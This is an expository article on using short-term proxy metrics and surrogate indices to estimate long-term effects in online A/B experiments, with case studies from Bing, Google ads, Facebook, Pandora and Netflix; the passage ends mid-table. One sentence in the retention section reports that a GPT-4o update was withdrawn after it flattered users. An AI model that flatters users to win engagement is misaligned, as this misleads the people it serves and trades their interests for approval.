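A less encouraging test comes from Pandora, an internet radio service that plays advertisements between songs. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. The highest level had more than twice as many advertisements as the lowest. According to a Toulouse School of Economics notice for a seminar on the experiment (TSE, 2019), the researchers estimated that listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a month-long experiment would have found.

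Goli and colleagues could check conclusions drawn from observational data against these results. Sigerson and colleagues report that the methods they tried included following the same listeners over time, adjusting for many recorded variables, and using instrumental variables (factors that change how many advertisements people hear but should not otherwise affect their listening). The estimates of long-term effects were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

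One possible reason is that people who listen more also hear more advertisements, so advertising can be associated with heavier listening even if it drives listeners away. Goli and colleagues were estimating the effect of advertising directly, not testing a surrogate index, but an index learned from observational data also depends on the analyst having recorded every confounder. Pandora's data were unusually rich, but adjusting for them did not reliably remove the bias.

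Biased estimates can still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop had built indices from observational data and found that effects on the index correlated strongly with long-term effects in their experiments. They judged an index by whether it led to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome, an easier standard to meet than estimating the size of the effect correctly. But participants cautioned that most platforms have too few long experiments to notice when an index fails, and they preferred to learn proxies from experiments where they could.

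### Correcting the predictions with a labelled subset

Sometimes the analyst has the true outcome for only some of the participants in an experiment. Suppose a shop enrols customers in an email experiment over four weeks and counts each customer's purchases in the two weeks after they join. Halfway through the third week, it has data on website visits for nearly all the customers enrolled so far, but final purchase counts for only a fifth of them. Statisticians call the customers with final results "labelled".

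The shop could use only the labelled customers, which is safe but wastes most of the data. Or it could fit a surrogate index to them and apply it to everyone, which is precise but relies on surrogacy. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, offers a compromise. Its later version, PPI++, estimates the treatment effect as

τ̂ = τ̂(Y, labelled) + λ × [τ̂(Ŷ, all) − τ̂(Ŷ, labelled)].

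Here Y is the actual outcome and Ŷ the predicted one. Each τ̂ on the right is the difference between the treatment and control averages, either for everyone or for the labelled customers only. λ sets how much weight the predictions get. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labelled customers.

Suppose the email raised purchases by 3.0 points among labelled customers. The model predicts a rise of 2.0 points for those customers and 1.5 for everyone, so the surrogate-index estimate would be 1.5. PPI++ treats the half-point difference between the two predictions as a sign that the labelled customers responded unusually well by chance. With λ = 0.8, it lowers the estimate from 3.0 to 3.0 + 0.8 × (1.5 − 2.0) = 2.6.

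The model was wrong about the labelled customers by a full point, but this does not bias the result. If the labelled customers are a random sample, the two predicted effects are equal on average, so the term in brackets averages zero however bad the model is. (This is exactly true for a model and a λ fixed in advance, and approximately true in large samples when the analyst estimates both from the data.)

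The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the simplest case, where the arms have equal sizes and the same variances, λ is the covariance of Y and Ŷ divided by the variance of Ŷ. If the predictions are useless, λ is near zero, so they have little effect on the estimate. The tradeoff is that PPI++ gains much less precision than a surrogate index whose assumptions hold.

### When the index fails without warning

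Chen compared seven estimators in eleven simulated settings, running up to 2,000 experiments for each case. The estimators included the surrogate index, PPI++, and a baseline that uses only labelled people. Chen had set the true effect and could therefore check each method's coverage, which is the share of its confidence intervals that contain that effect. For a 95% interval, coverage should be about 95%.

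When surrogacy held and a fifth of the 10,000 people were labelled, the index's typical error was 2.9 times smaller than the baseline's, while PPI++'s was only 1.4 times smaller. In a simulation of the shop's timetable, the index was as precise after two and a half weeks as an estimate made after waiting six weeks for every result. PPI++ saved about half a week.

Chen then let some of the treatment's effect bypass the proxy. Write τ for the total effect and δ for the part that does not go through the proxy. Then

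ρ = δ / τ

is the share of the effect that the proxy misses.

| ρ | Coverage of surrogate index | Coverage of PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 0.2 | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 0.4 | 2.1% | 95.7% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 95.0% |

If a fifth of the effect bypasses the proxy, nearly a third of the index's intervals don't contain the true effect, even though most analysts would be satisfied with a proxy that captures the other four fifths.

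Since PPI++ does not rely on surrogacy, an analyst can check the index by testing whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. However, the test often misses violations that matter. With 10,000 people, Chen found that the index's coverage fell below 90% at ρ = 0.09, but the test did not flag a problem in more than half of datasets until ρ reached 0.37. At ρ = 0.2, it flagged only 13.6% of datasets.

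Because the index is so precise, even a bias that is hard to detect can make its intervals unreliable. At ρ = 0.2 its bias was 0.036, about one and a half times its own chance error of 0.025, which is enough to make many of its narrow intervals miss the true value. The test has difficulty detecting this bias because it also depends on PPI++, whose chance error was 0.051.

A larger sample doesn't solve this. With 100,000 people, the range was from 0.03 to 0.16. The test could detect smaller violations, but the index's intervals also narrowed, so smaller violations could make them unreliable. Chen located both ends of the range in only one type of simulation, with a fifth of people labelled, and does not claim that such a range exists in every setting.

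Two real experiments suggest that the problem also occurs outside simulations. In the Hillstrom dataset, a retailer randomly assigned 64,000 customers to receive an email about men's clothing, one about women's clothing, or no email. Chen pooled the two email groups and used website visits as the proxy for purchases. The emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7% and the share who bought something from 0.57% to 1.07%.

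Using visits as a proxy for purchases underestimated the effect of the emails, even though nobody bought without visiting. Among visitors, 6.4% of those who got an email made a purchase, against 5.4% of those who did not, though the difference was not quite statistically significant after adjusting for customers' characteristics. An index learned from all visitors together uses a single rate of about 6.1%. Multiplying that rate by the 6.1 extra visitors per 100 customers gives 0.37 extra buyers, compared with 0.50 in the experiment.

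Chen hid the purchases of a random 80% of customers, estimated the effect, and repeated this 500 times. The surrogate index had a bias of 24.9%, and its intervals contained the full-data estimate only 7.2% of the time. The test detected a violation in 11% of the repetitions. PPI++ had a bias of 1.6%, and its intervals contained the full-data estimate 97.2% of the time, but it was only 3% more precise than using just the 20% of customers whose purchases were not hidden.

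The other experiment, from the advertising company Criteo, covered nearly 14 million people and had a similar violation. On the full data, the index was 49% too low, and the test caught the problem every time. In random subsamples of 300,000 people, the index's intervals never contained the full-data estimate, but the test flagged only 21.5% of them. The test needed around a million people to catch the problem more than half the time, which is more than many companies could put into a single experiment.

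### Where PPI++ falls short

PPI++ requires true outcomes from the current experiment. A platform that wants to estimate six-month retention from seven days of data has none, so it would have to use an index learned from earlier users and assume that the relation between early data and retention still holds.

The method also needs enough examples of the outcome it predicts. In Criteo subsamples of 30,000 people, PPI++ confidence intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. About 900 people in each subsample were both labelled and in the control group, and at a conversion rate of 0.19%, only about two of them would have converted. With so few conversions, the estimate does not follow the normal distribution that the usual confidence interval assumes.

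A more awkward problem is that labelled people are often not a random sample. In the shop's experiment, they are the customers who joined first. Chen simulated a case in which the treatment's effect grew during enrolment, through a channel that bypassed the proxy. PPI++ underestimated the average effect by 34%, with coverage of 57%. The surrogate index did worse, with a bias of 40% and coverage of 0%. Early customers hadn't experienced the larger effect, so neither method could recover it from their data.

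In another simulation, the treatment worked better for some kinds of customer than for others and the mix of customers changed over time, but surrogacy still held. The estimate was 47% too low using only the labelled customers, 5% too low using PPI++, and almost exactly right using the surrogate index. PPI++ is therefore not always the safer choice. It needs a representative labelled sample to correct for a bad proxy, while the surrogate index needs a good proxy to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

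Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis when labelling is random and there are enough labelled outcomes, with the index as a secondary check. But the index did better for deciding which changes to launch. Chen simulated sets of 200 small experiments, launching each change that showed a statistically significant improvement. Decisions based on the index missed 40% of the gain that perfect decisions would have achieved, compared with 74% for PPI++ and 84% for labelled people alone, because many small improvements were not statistically significant under the noisier methods.

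The index had that advantage because effects on the proxy and the outcome mostly had the same sign. When Chen reversed the sign in a tenth of the experiments, the index still missed less of the gain than PPI++ (55% against 72%), but it led to more than 3 harmful changes in each set of 200, up from about 0.2.

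## Long-running experiments as a check on short-term metrics

In the simulations, Chen chose how often a change would have opposite effects on the proxy and the outcome. To find out how often that happens on a real platform, a company has to leave some of its randomised experiments running for months or years.

### What random assignment identifies

Suppose n users enrol in an experiment. Write Y_i(1, t) for user i's outcome on day t with the new version, and Y_i(0, t) for her outcome with the old one. The average treatment effect on day t is

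τ(t) = (1/n) × Σ [Y_i(1, t) − Y_i(0, t)].

Random assignment makes the difference between the two groups' averages an unbiased estimate of τ(t), the treatment effect at day t, but only for the outcome the company recorded, the users who enrolled and the period the experiment ran. A seven-day test can estimate τ(7), but randomisation does not establish how τ(7) relates to τ(180).

An experiment can correctly estimate a change's effect on recorded clicks and still be wrong about its effect on actual clicks. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft test of some extra code that ran whenever a user clicked a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet clicks appeared to rise. Browsers such as Safari often drop the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive.

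Most platform experiments last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer. Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically take four months, and Pinterest ran a test of badges for over a year.

### How effects usually change

Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop regarded sign reversals as rare, but effects often change in size. At Pinterest, the badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. In a YouTube experiment with more varied recommendations, the effect on daily viewers kept growing for more than four months.

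Metrics based on retention are especially slow to settle. Participants reported that on social media a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its eventual size exponentially, the share reached after t days is 1 − 2^(−t/30), which gives 15% after a week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months. Detecting an effect at 15% of its eventual size takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

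Even so, participants found it hard to improve on an "autosurrogate", which is the short-run effect on the target metric itself, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. A team that cares about daily active users in six months would look at daily active users this week. Participants mostly judged autosurrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-run result, which is an easier test than predicting the size of the long-run effect. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, the two-week and two-month results led to the same decision.

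Some targets have no useful short-term version. A test shorter than a month cannot measure monthly active users, and few people book a trip in any given week. Participants also distrusted autosurrogates for new products, radical redesigns and revenue, which a company can often raise for a while at the expense of engagement.

The claim that reversals are rare rests largely on what participants have seen inside their companies. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because long experiments are expensive. Companies tend to reserve them for major changes, whose effects may differ from those of ordinary ones.

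Microsoft's evidence is public. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment in which users getting used to a feature, or tiring of it, turned a statistically significant effect into a significant effect in the opposite direction. This definition of a reversal is strict, because it excludes an early gain too small to be significant, even if a significant loss followed.

### Four reversals

Participants named a few areas where reversals are more common. One is "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Another is pricing experiments in which the results depend on how far ahead people book. The third is content quality and relevance, which covers all four of these cases:

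| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Bing shows worse search results | Sessions per user up for three days | Sessions per user down, significantly so after almost two weeks |
| Facebook removes quality terms from ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Usage down | Usage up after a year |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |

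The most detailed evidence comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where a bug in one experiment gave users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the advertisements looked better next to bad results. Bing's managers had been using query share and revenue to measure progress.

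To see what went wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose each user starts 10 sessions a month and makes 2 queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. If worse results cut this to 9.5 sessions but raise queries per session to 2.4, the total rises to 22.8 even though people return less often. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for evaluating experiments.

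Sessions per user can also mislead for a few days. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) ran a 47-day experiment on 2.2 million people in early 2011. About half of them got an older, worse ranking algorithm. In the first three days, these users started more sessions than the control group. The number then fell, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, users with the worse algorithm were active on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 in the control group.

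The problem showed up earlier in queries per session. On the first day, users with the worse algorithm made 3.66 unique queries per session, against 3.57 in the control group. A team that took more searching as a sign of enthusiasm would have misread this increase.

The average effects were small partly because the top three results for many searches stayed the same. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 5,000 users in each group who first ran one of the badly affected searches after the third week. For about a week, those with worse results made more unique queries than the control group, then fewer. Their sessions per user fell by 5% in the first few days and by 20% at the worst point. Searches for a known site, such as "facebook", rose from about 40% to as much as 64% of their queries.

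People seem to have tried harder for a week, then kept using Bing only for easy tasks. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the full groups, because three weeks of the worse algorithm could already have affected who ran those searches.

Cunningham and colleagues give fewer numbers for the other cases. Their YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a 2017 book. For the Facebook group with fewer quality terms, they cite an internal document for the early rise and a 2023 book for the later fall, but don't say how large the fall was.

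In the notification experiment, Facebook sent people only a few notifications, the ones it predicted they would rate highly in a survey. Usage fell at first, but the team kept the experiment running for a year because it suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes the team's explanation that people took a long time to change their habits, and that fewer interruptions led them to visit more of their own accord.

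### How Google measured what users had learned

If a change to a product alters people's habits, some of the effect should last after the change is reversed. Kohavi and colleagues saw this at Bing, where users who had a very bad experience because of a bug had still not fully returned to their earlier behaviour three months later. This was a nuisance for Microsoft because Bing reused the same groups of users in later experiments. Google's search advertising team used the same effect to measure learning.

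Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) wanted to know whether seeing many ads, or bad ones, teaches people to ignore ads. They called this effect "ads blindness" and its opposite "ads sightedness". In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, they explain why an ordinary long A/B test could not answer the question.

Let A be the usual ads and B the new version. Write Y(h, s) for the clicks of users who have had version h for months and get version s today. After several months, the difference between the two groups in an A/B test is

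Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(A, B) − Y(A, A)] + [Y(B, B) − Y(A, B)].

The first bracket is the immediate effect of getting B today, and the second is the effect of what users have learned from months of B. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system. Even a small shift can hide the learned effect, and the team found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model.

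So the team changed the experiment. In the simplest version, everyone gets A once the treatment period ends. Both groups now get the same ads, so any remaining difference, Y(B, A) − Y(A, A), must come from their different histories. But the team can't measure this difference until the treatment period is over, which may take months.

To get results sooner, the team also shows B to a fresh group of users each day, drawn at random from a large pool that almost always gets A. These users have a history of A but get B today, which is the missing combination Y(A, B). Google identified users by their browser cookies, so it called this a cookie-day experiment.

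Suppose that on the first day, more ads raise clicks per 1,000 searches from 100 to 110. Three months later, the figures are:

| Group | Past three months | Today | Clicks per 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Usual ads | Usual ads | 90 |
| Fresh each day | Usual ads | More ads | 101 |
| Treated throughout | More ads | More ads | 95 |

An analyst with only the first and last groups would see the gain fall from 10 clicks to 5, and might attribute a loss of 5 clicks to learning. The fresh group shows that the immediate effect has risen to 11 clicks, so learning has reduced the gain by 6.

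For ten changes to Google's ads, the learned change in people's willingness to click followed roughly

L(t) = L_∞ × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where L_∞ is the eventual change and k is the speed of learning. The value of k was about the same for all ten. With a shared k, an analyst can estimate L_∞ before learning is complete by dividing the change so far by the share that should have happened by then. Learning on mobile phones was still increasing after many weeks, however, so stopping early leaves a lot to extrapolation. Goli and colleagues' Pandora experiment points to the same risk.

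*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove the learning. Relevant ads with good landing pages made people more willing to click later. The team used this to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures of ad quality. They had few examples to fit it to, because each came from a study of about three months, and several studies tested similar changes. The model worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads system, but the effects of user interface changes were much harder to model.

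As a result, in 2011 Google altered the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. A team relying on short tests would probably have kept the extra ads, because they brought in more money at first.

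### What a long experiment can still miss

Running an experiment for longer helps with novelty effects, which occur when people try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest. Workshop participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform ignores the first few days of data because of these effects.

But early trends are often noise. If a change has no effect, the estimate after one day has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of three-week estimates. As more data arrive, the estimate tends to drift back towards zero. When the early estimate is negative, a hopeful team can mistake this drift for users coming to like the feature. Kohavi and colleagues show a convincing upward trend over four days in a test where both groups had the same version.

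More time does not always bring more precision either. The width of the confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / mean) / √n.

A longer experiment enrols more users, which normally makes estimates more precise. For sessions per user at Bing, however, the standard deviation also grew faster than the mean, which nearly cancelled the benefit. Over 31 days, the width of the confidence interval relative to the mean changed by less than 10%. To measure such a metric more precisely, a company needs more users per day.

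Teams also choose which experiments to run for a long time. Kohavi and colleagues see little value in extending an experiment that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. This is sensible if early losses rarely turn into gains, but a company that always follows the advice will never see the cases where they do. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had reduced watch time at three weeks, and Facebook's notification filter also began with a loss. Early losses may therefore turn into gains more often than they appear to in the experiments that teams choose to extend.

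Participants said that teams usually end an ordinary experiment once it shows a very large effect, and are especially quick to do so when the effect is obviously bad. As a result, a company has plenty of evidence on whether its proxy predicts modest gains but little on whether it predicts serious harm.

A short enrolment period can also bias the result, because frequent users are more likely to visit during it. Suppose half of a platform's users visit daily and the other half visit on one random day a month. An experiment that enrols users for a week will include all of the daily users but only 23% of the monthly ones, so 81% of its participants will be daily users. If the change raises retention by 2 points among daily users and lowers it by 3 points among monthly users, the experiment will show a gain of about 1.1 points, even though the change lowers retention by 0.5 points across all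 users. Following the same participants for six months would not correct this bias.

The formula for τ(t) also assumes that each user's outcome depends only on the version that user sees. On a social network, people in the treatment group may comment more, which brings back their friends in the control group, so the comparison understates the effect. Writers and advertisers also adapt to a change once everyone has it, but they have little reason to adapt while only 1% of users have it.

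In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed, which mostly showed the newest posts first, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues note that experiments of this kind measure the effects on viewers but not on the people who write the posts.

The treatment may also change during the experiment. If a company keeps some users on an old design and updates the new one every week, the difference after a year reflects about 50 versions, so it doesn't show what the latest version would have done alone. An algorithm that learns from user data can change even if nobody updates it. Facebook presumably kept adjusting its ranking during the two years in which one group had fewer quality terms, so the later fall in activity may not be due only to the terms it removed at the start.

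A permanent change also keeps affecting people after a short test ends. Two users may be equally active in the first week but diverge later because only one still gets clickbait. The surrogacy condition then fails, however carefully the company measures the first week.

### Retention is also a proxy

Even a perfect estimate of six-month retention may not show whether users benefit. People can keep returning to a service out of habit, or because their friends are there. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they don't like them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well in A/B tests but flattered users.

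Companies can survey users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe did this. Few people answer, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

Broader questions about satisfaction or well-being are closer to what matters, but ranking changes seldom affect the answers enough for a typical experiment to detect. An experiment that finds no significant change in well-being may just have had too few participants.

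Another approach is to measure what a service is worth to its users. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) describes a nine-year experiment in which a random group of Facebook users saw no ads in their feeds. In spring 2022, researchers measured how much 53,083 users valued Facebook through an account deactivation experiment designed to make honest answers in the users' interest. This gives researchers a measure of value that they can't get from time on the site. But someone may demand a lot of money to leave Facebook because she finds it hard to stop, and researchers can't distinguish that from enjoyment using the price alone.

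## Learning proxies from many past experiments

A company learns from one long experiment how a single change turned out. If it has kept the results of a few hundred such experiments, it can check whether changes that raised a short-term metric usually raised the long-term metric too, and by how much.

To estimate how effects on clicks after a week relate to effects on retention after six months, an analyst can borrow the trial-level analysis that medical researchers use. She treats each past experiment as one data point and fits a line through them. The slope estimates how much the effect on retention changes with each unit of effect on clicks, so she can use the line to predict the retention effect of a new experiment that has only a week of data. Because the line is based on changes the company made, it avoids the error in the clickbait example, where the analyst compared busy people with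 idle ones.

Most changes to a website have tiny effects, and if chance puts more busy people in one group than the other, that difference can still affect the estimate.

### Why the obvious regression misleads

The analyst has only estimates of each change's true effects, and both estimates for an experiment come from the same users. Random assignment balances the two groups on average, but in any one experiment the treatment group may happen to include slightly more people with free time. Those people click more and stay longer, so the experiment overestimates both effects. In another experiment the treatment group may include slightly fewer of them, and both estimates are too low. Across many experiments, these errors alone would make a plot of one estimate against the other slope upward.

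Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, write the problem as

expected covariance of estimated effects = Λ + (4/n) × Ω.

Here Λ is the covariance of the true effects across experiments, Ω is the covariance of the metrics among users in the same group, and n is the number of users in each experiment, half of them in each group. The number of experiments does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias.

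Suppose that a company's changes tend to raise clicks by means of clickbait, so that the true slope is negative:

| | Variance of effect on clicks | Covariance with effect on retention | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Noise | 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Estimated effects | 5 | 2.2 | 0.44 |

The fitted slope is the sum of the covariances divided by the sum of the variances, not the sum of the slopes. Here it is 2.2 / 5 = 0.44, so the analyst would recommend changes that raise clicks, even though those changes drive people away on average. Bigger experiments would help, but perhaps not enough. With ten times as many users in each, the slope would still be slightly positive (0.04 / 1.4 = 0.03), and getting the sign right would take more than twelve times the original number.

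Sigerson and colleagues describe how to see the bias by randomly shuffling the group labels within each past experiment, so that no "treatment" has any effect, and then fitting the line again. In the example, the slope would be 0.6.

Bibaut and colleagues found the same distortion in 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment to one million users, which is more than most companies can put into every test, the slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million.

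### Removing the shared noise

One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves, then estimate the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on retention from the other. The halves contain different people, so the chance errors in the two estimates are independent. In the example, the covariance becomes −0.2, which has the right sign.

The slope is still wrong. Each half has only half the users, which doubles the noise variance to 8, so the slope is −0.2 / (1 + 8), or about −0.02. To fix this, the analyst can instead divide by the covariance between the two halves' estimates of the effect on clicks. Only the true effect is common to both halves, so that covariance is 1 on average, and the slope comes out at −0.2. Bibaut and colleagues' jackknife estimator extends this idea by comparing each user with all the others in the same experiment. It wastes less data, but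 the company has to process the records of every user in every experiment.

The other remedy needs only summary figures. A company with millions of users can measure precisely how clicks and retention vary together across those users, so it can calculate the noise term and subtract it. In the example, 5 − 4 = 1 and 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2, which again gives a slope of −0.2. This assumes that the noise covariance per user is the same in every experiment, which is reasonable if they all draw on the same user base.

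At Netflix, subtraction cut the bias in the covariance by a median of about 63%. The benchmark was the same method applied to the full-sized experiments, so the result shows that the method handles smaller samples but is weaker evidence that its estimates are correct.

Even a correct slope may not equal the effect of clicks on retention. Bibaut and colleagues show that it does if the changes affect retention only through clicks, or if their other effects on retention are unrelated to their effects on clicks. If the changes that raise clicks the most also annoy people the most, neither condition holds. The slope then only summarises how clicks and retention moved together in past changes.

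### Testing the decision rule directly

Instead of the slope, a company may need only a rule for deciding what to launch, such as "launch whatever raises clicks". In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) propose judging a rule by the total gain in the long-term metric that the company would have seen if it had used the rule to decide every past experiment.

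Adding up the estimated long-term effects of the changes that the rule would have launched overstates the rule's benefit, because some of those changes were picked by luck and the total counts that luck as a gain. This is called the winner's curse. Shared noise makes it worse, because a treatment group with high clicks by chance tends to have high retention by chance too.

If effects and noise in the clickbait example are normally distributed around zero, launching every change that raises clicks appears to increase retention by 0.39 units per experiment but actually reduces it by 0.036.

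Chou and colleagues therefore cross-validate the rule. They divide each experiment's users into, say, ten parts, use nine to decide whether to launch, and measure the long-term effect on the remaining one. They repeat this until each part has been held out once. In the example, the expected result is a loss of 0.034. This slightly understates the loss because the rule uses only nine tenths of the users to decide. With two parts, it would use only half, and the expected result would be a loss of 0.027.

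Netflix used the method on 123 past tests to compare its existing proxy with a new one. Under the favoured rule, Netflix would launch whichever version gained the most on the new proxy, as long as its gain on either proxy was statistically significant. The estimated improvement in the long-term metric was about 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. This is usually considered suggestive evidence, but switching took little effort, and Netflix adopted the rule. Under cross-validation, the rule performed about as well as a simpler one that used only the new proxy, though it would have looked far better without cross-validation.

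### When the noise is useful

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, accepts that shared noise biases the slope but questions whether a company choosing among proxies should remove the bias. The company needs to rank the proxies correctly, and it can still do that with biased slopes.

Take two candidates, A and B, of which A is truly the better:

| Covariance with the long-term metric | A | B | Gap |
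|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shared noise | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed, on average | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A ranks first on both the true and the observed covariances. But the company estimates the observed covariances from a limited number of experiments, so they contain chance error. Subtracting the shared noise shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing that error. To rank the candidates as reliably as before, the company would need a standard error four times smaller, which requires sixteen times as many experiments.

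The argument depends on better proxies also having more noise in common with the long-term metric. Provenzano checked this on 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at Zalando, an online retailer. The candidates ranked similarly by shared noise and by agreement with the long-term metric across separate halves of the customers (a rank correlation of 0.65). This is plausible, since both measures may reflect how closely two metrics are related in general.

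In a simulation based on the same archive, the uncorrected method ordered 82% of pairs correctly. Subtracting the noise covariance lowered this to 73%, and the most aggressive correction lowered it to 64%. A milder correction, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy's own effects, did best at 85%. When Provenzano set the noise covariance to zero, the uncorrected method fell to 60%, so its earlier accuracy had depended on the noise.

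It is unclear how far this applies elsewhere. Only about 10% of the observed variation in long-term effects at Zalando reflected real differences between experiments, compared with at least 97.6% in Bibaut and colleagues' simulations, so the two papers describe very different conditions. On real experiments that Provenzano had held back, the methods ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulation, but no single difference between them was statistically significant.

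The noise in the clickbait example also makes bad metrics look good, so a company that kept it would prefer the metrics it should avoid. Provenzano recommends that each company check its own archive by splitting customers. A company that needs a conversion rate as well as a ranking still has to correct the slope.

### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment

Suppose the analyst now knows how the true effects are related. The proxy whose true effects track the long-term metric most closely may still be a bad choice, because a new experiment gives only a noisy estimate of the effect on the proxy. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its estimated effect and the true long-term effect:

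quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / true variance).

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the two metrics, and the variances are those of the proxy's estimated and true effects. Suppose days active has ρ = 0.8, but its noise variance in a small experiment is four times the variance of its true effect. Clicks have ρ = 0.5, and their noise variance is only a quarter of the variance of their true effect.

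| Proxy | ρ | Quality in a small experiment | Quality with ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days active | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Clicks | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the small experiment, and days active is the better proxy in the large one. Because the answer depends on the experiment, no amount of past data will show which is better in general.

A company can also combine proxies. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights w that maximise

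wᵀc / √(wᵀ(V + N)w),

where c holds the covariances between the proxies' true effects and the long-term effect, V is the covariance matrix of the proxies' true effects, and N is that of their noise. An investor who wants the best return for a given risk solves the same problem. Two proxies that nearly duplicate each other won't both get large weights, just as an investor would not put everything into two similar shares. N shrinks as the experiment grows, so the weights shift towards proxies that are noisier but better aligned.

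Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated c and V from 307 tests of a recommendation system, using a statistical model that separates true effects from noise. They then evaluated the weights on held-out tests. The proxy with these weights had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for a combination with fixed weights and 0.26 for the best single metric.

These numbers are modest. If effects are normally distributed around zero, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy's estimated effect has the right sign about 60% of the time. The figure is low partly because it includes experiments with effects near zero. A team that acts only on statistically significant results would get the sign right more often.

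The method also needs many past experiments. An analyst who learns weights purely from experiments needs at least as many experiments as proxies, and Sigerson and colleagues report that many organisations have too few long-running experiments.

Sometimes the company can measure the metric it cares about during the experiment, but the effect is too small to detect. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, asks how much to trust the proxy in that case ("north star" is industry jargon for the metric that matters most). The method bases the decision on a weighted average:

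blend = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star.

The best value of a, the weight on the proxy, falls as the experiment grows, and reaches zero in an infinitely large one. Chou estimated it from 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment arms, using "clicks" as the proxy and "plays" as the north star. Clicks got all the weight with fewer than about two million users per arm, 52% with five million, the typical size, and about 10% with 25 million.

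Relying on the proxy alone becomes riskier as experiments get larger. If a change raises clicks but has no effect on plays, a small experiment will probably miss the rise in clicks and the company will do nothing, whereas a large one will detect it and the company will launch a useless change. In Chou's simulations, false positives under the proxy-only rule rose with sample size unless the proxy and the north star were perfectly aligned.

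Chou calculates that the blend would have had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every experiment size in the Netflix data. But Chou chose the weights to maximise that same return, so a test on later experiments would be more convincing. At the sizes Netflix uses, clicks alone (the proxy) would also have had a higher expected return than plays alone (the north star).

### Netflix's 200 tests

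Analysts can also use an archive of past experiments to test a proxy they learned some other way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, did this with 1,098 treatment arms from tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. Their model predicted each member's 63-day average on a metric from the member's first 14 days on that metric. They fitted the model to data on individual members, taken from before the test or from a similar test, and then compared its conclusions with the observed 63-day results.

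The 14-day model and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time on whether an effect was positive, negative or not statistically significant. Of the arms that would have been launched based on the 14-day model, 79% also had a significant gain at 63 days (the precision). But the model identified only 65% of the arms with a significant gain at 63 days (the recall).

These figures fit together because most arms are not worth launching. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 arms deserve a launch according to the 63-day result:

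| | Launch at 63 days | No launch at 63 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
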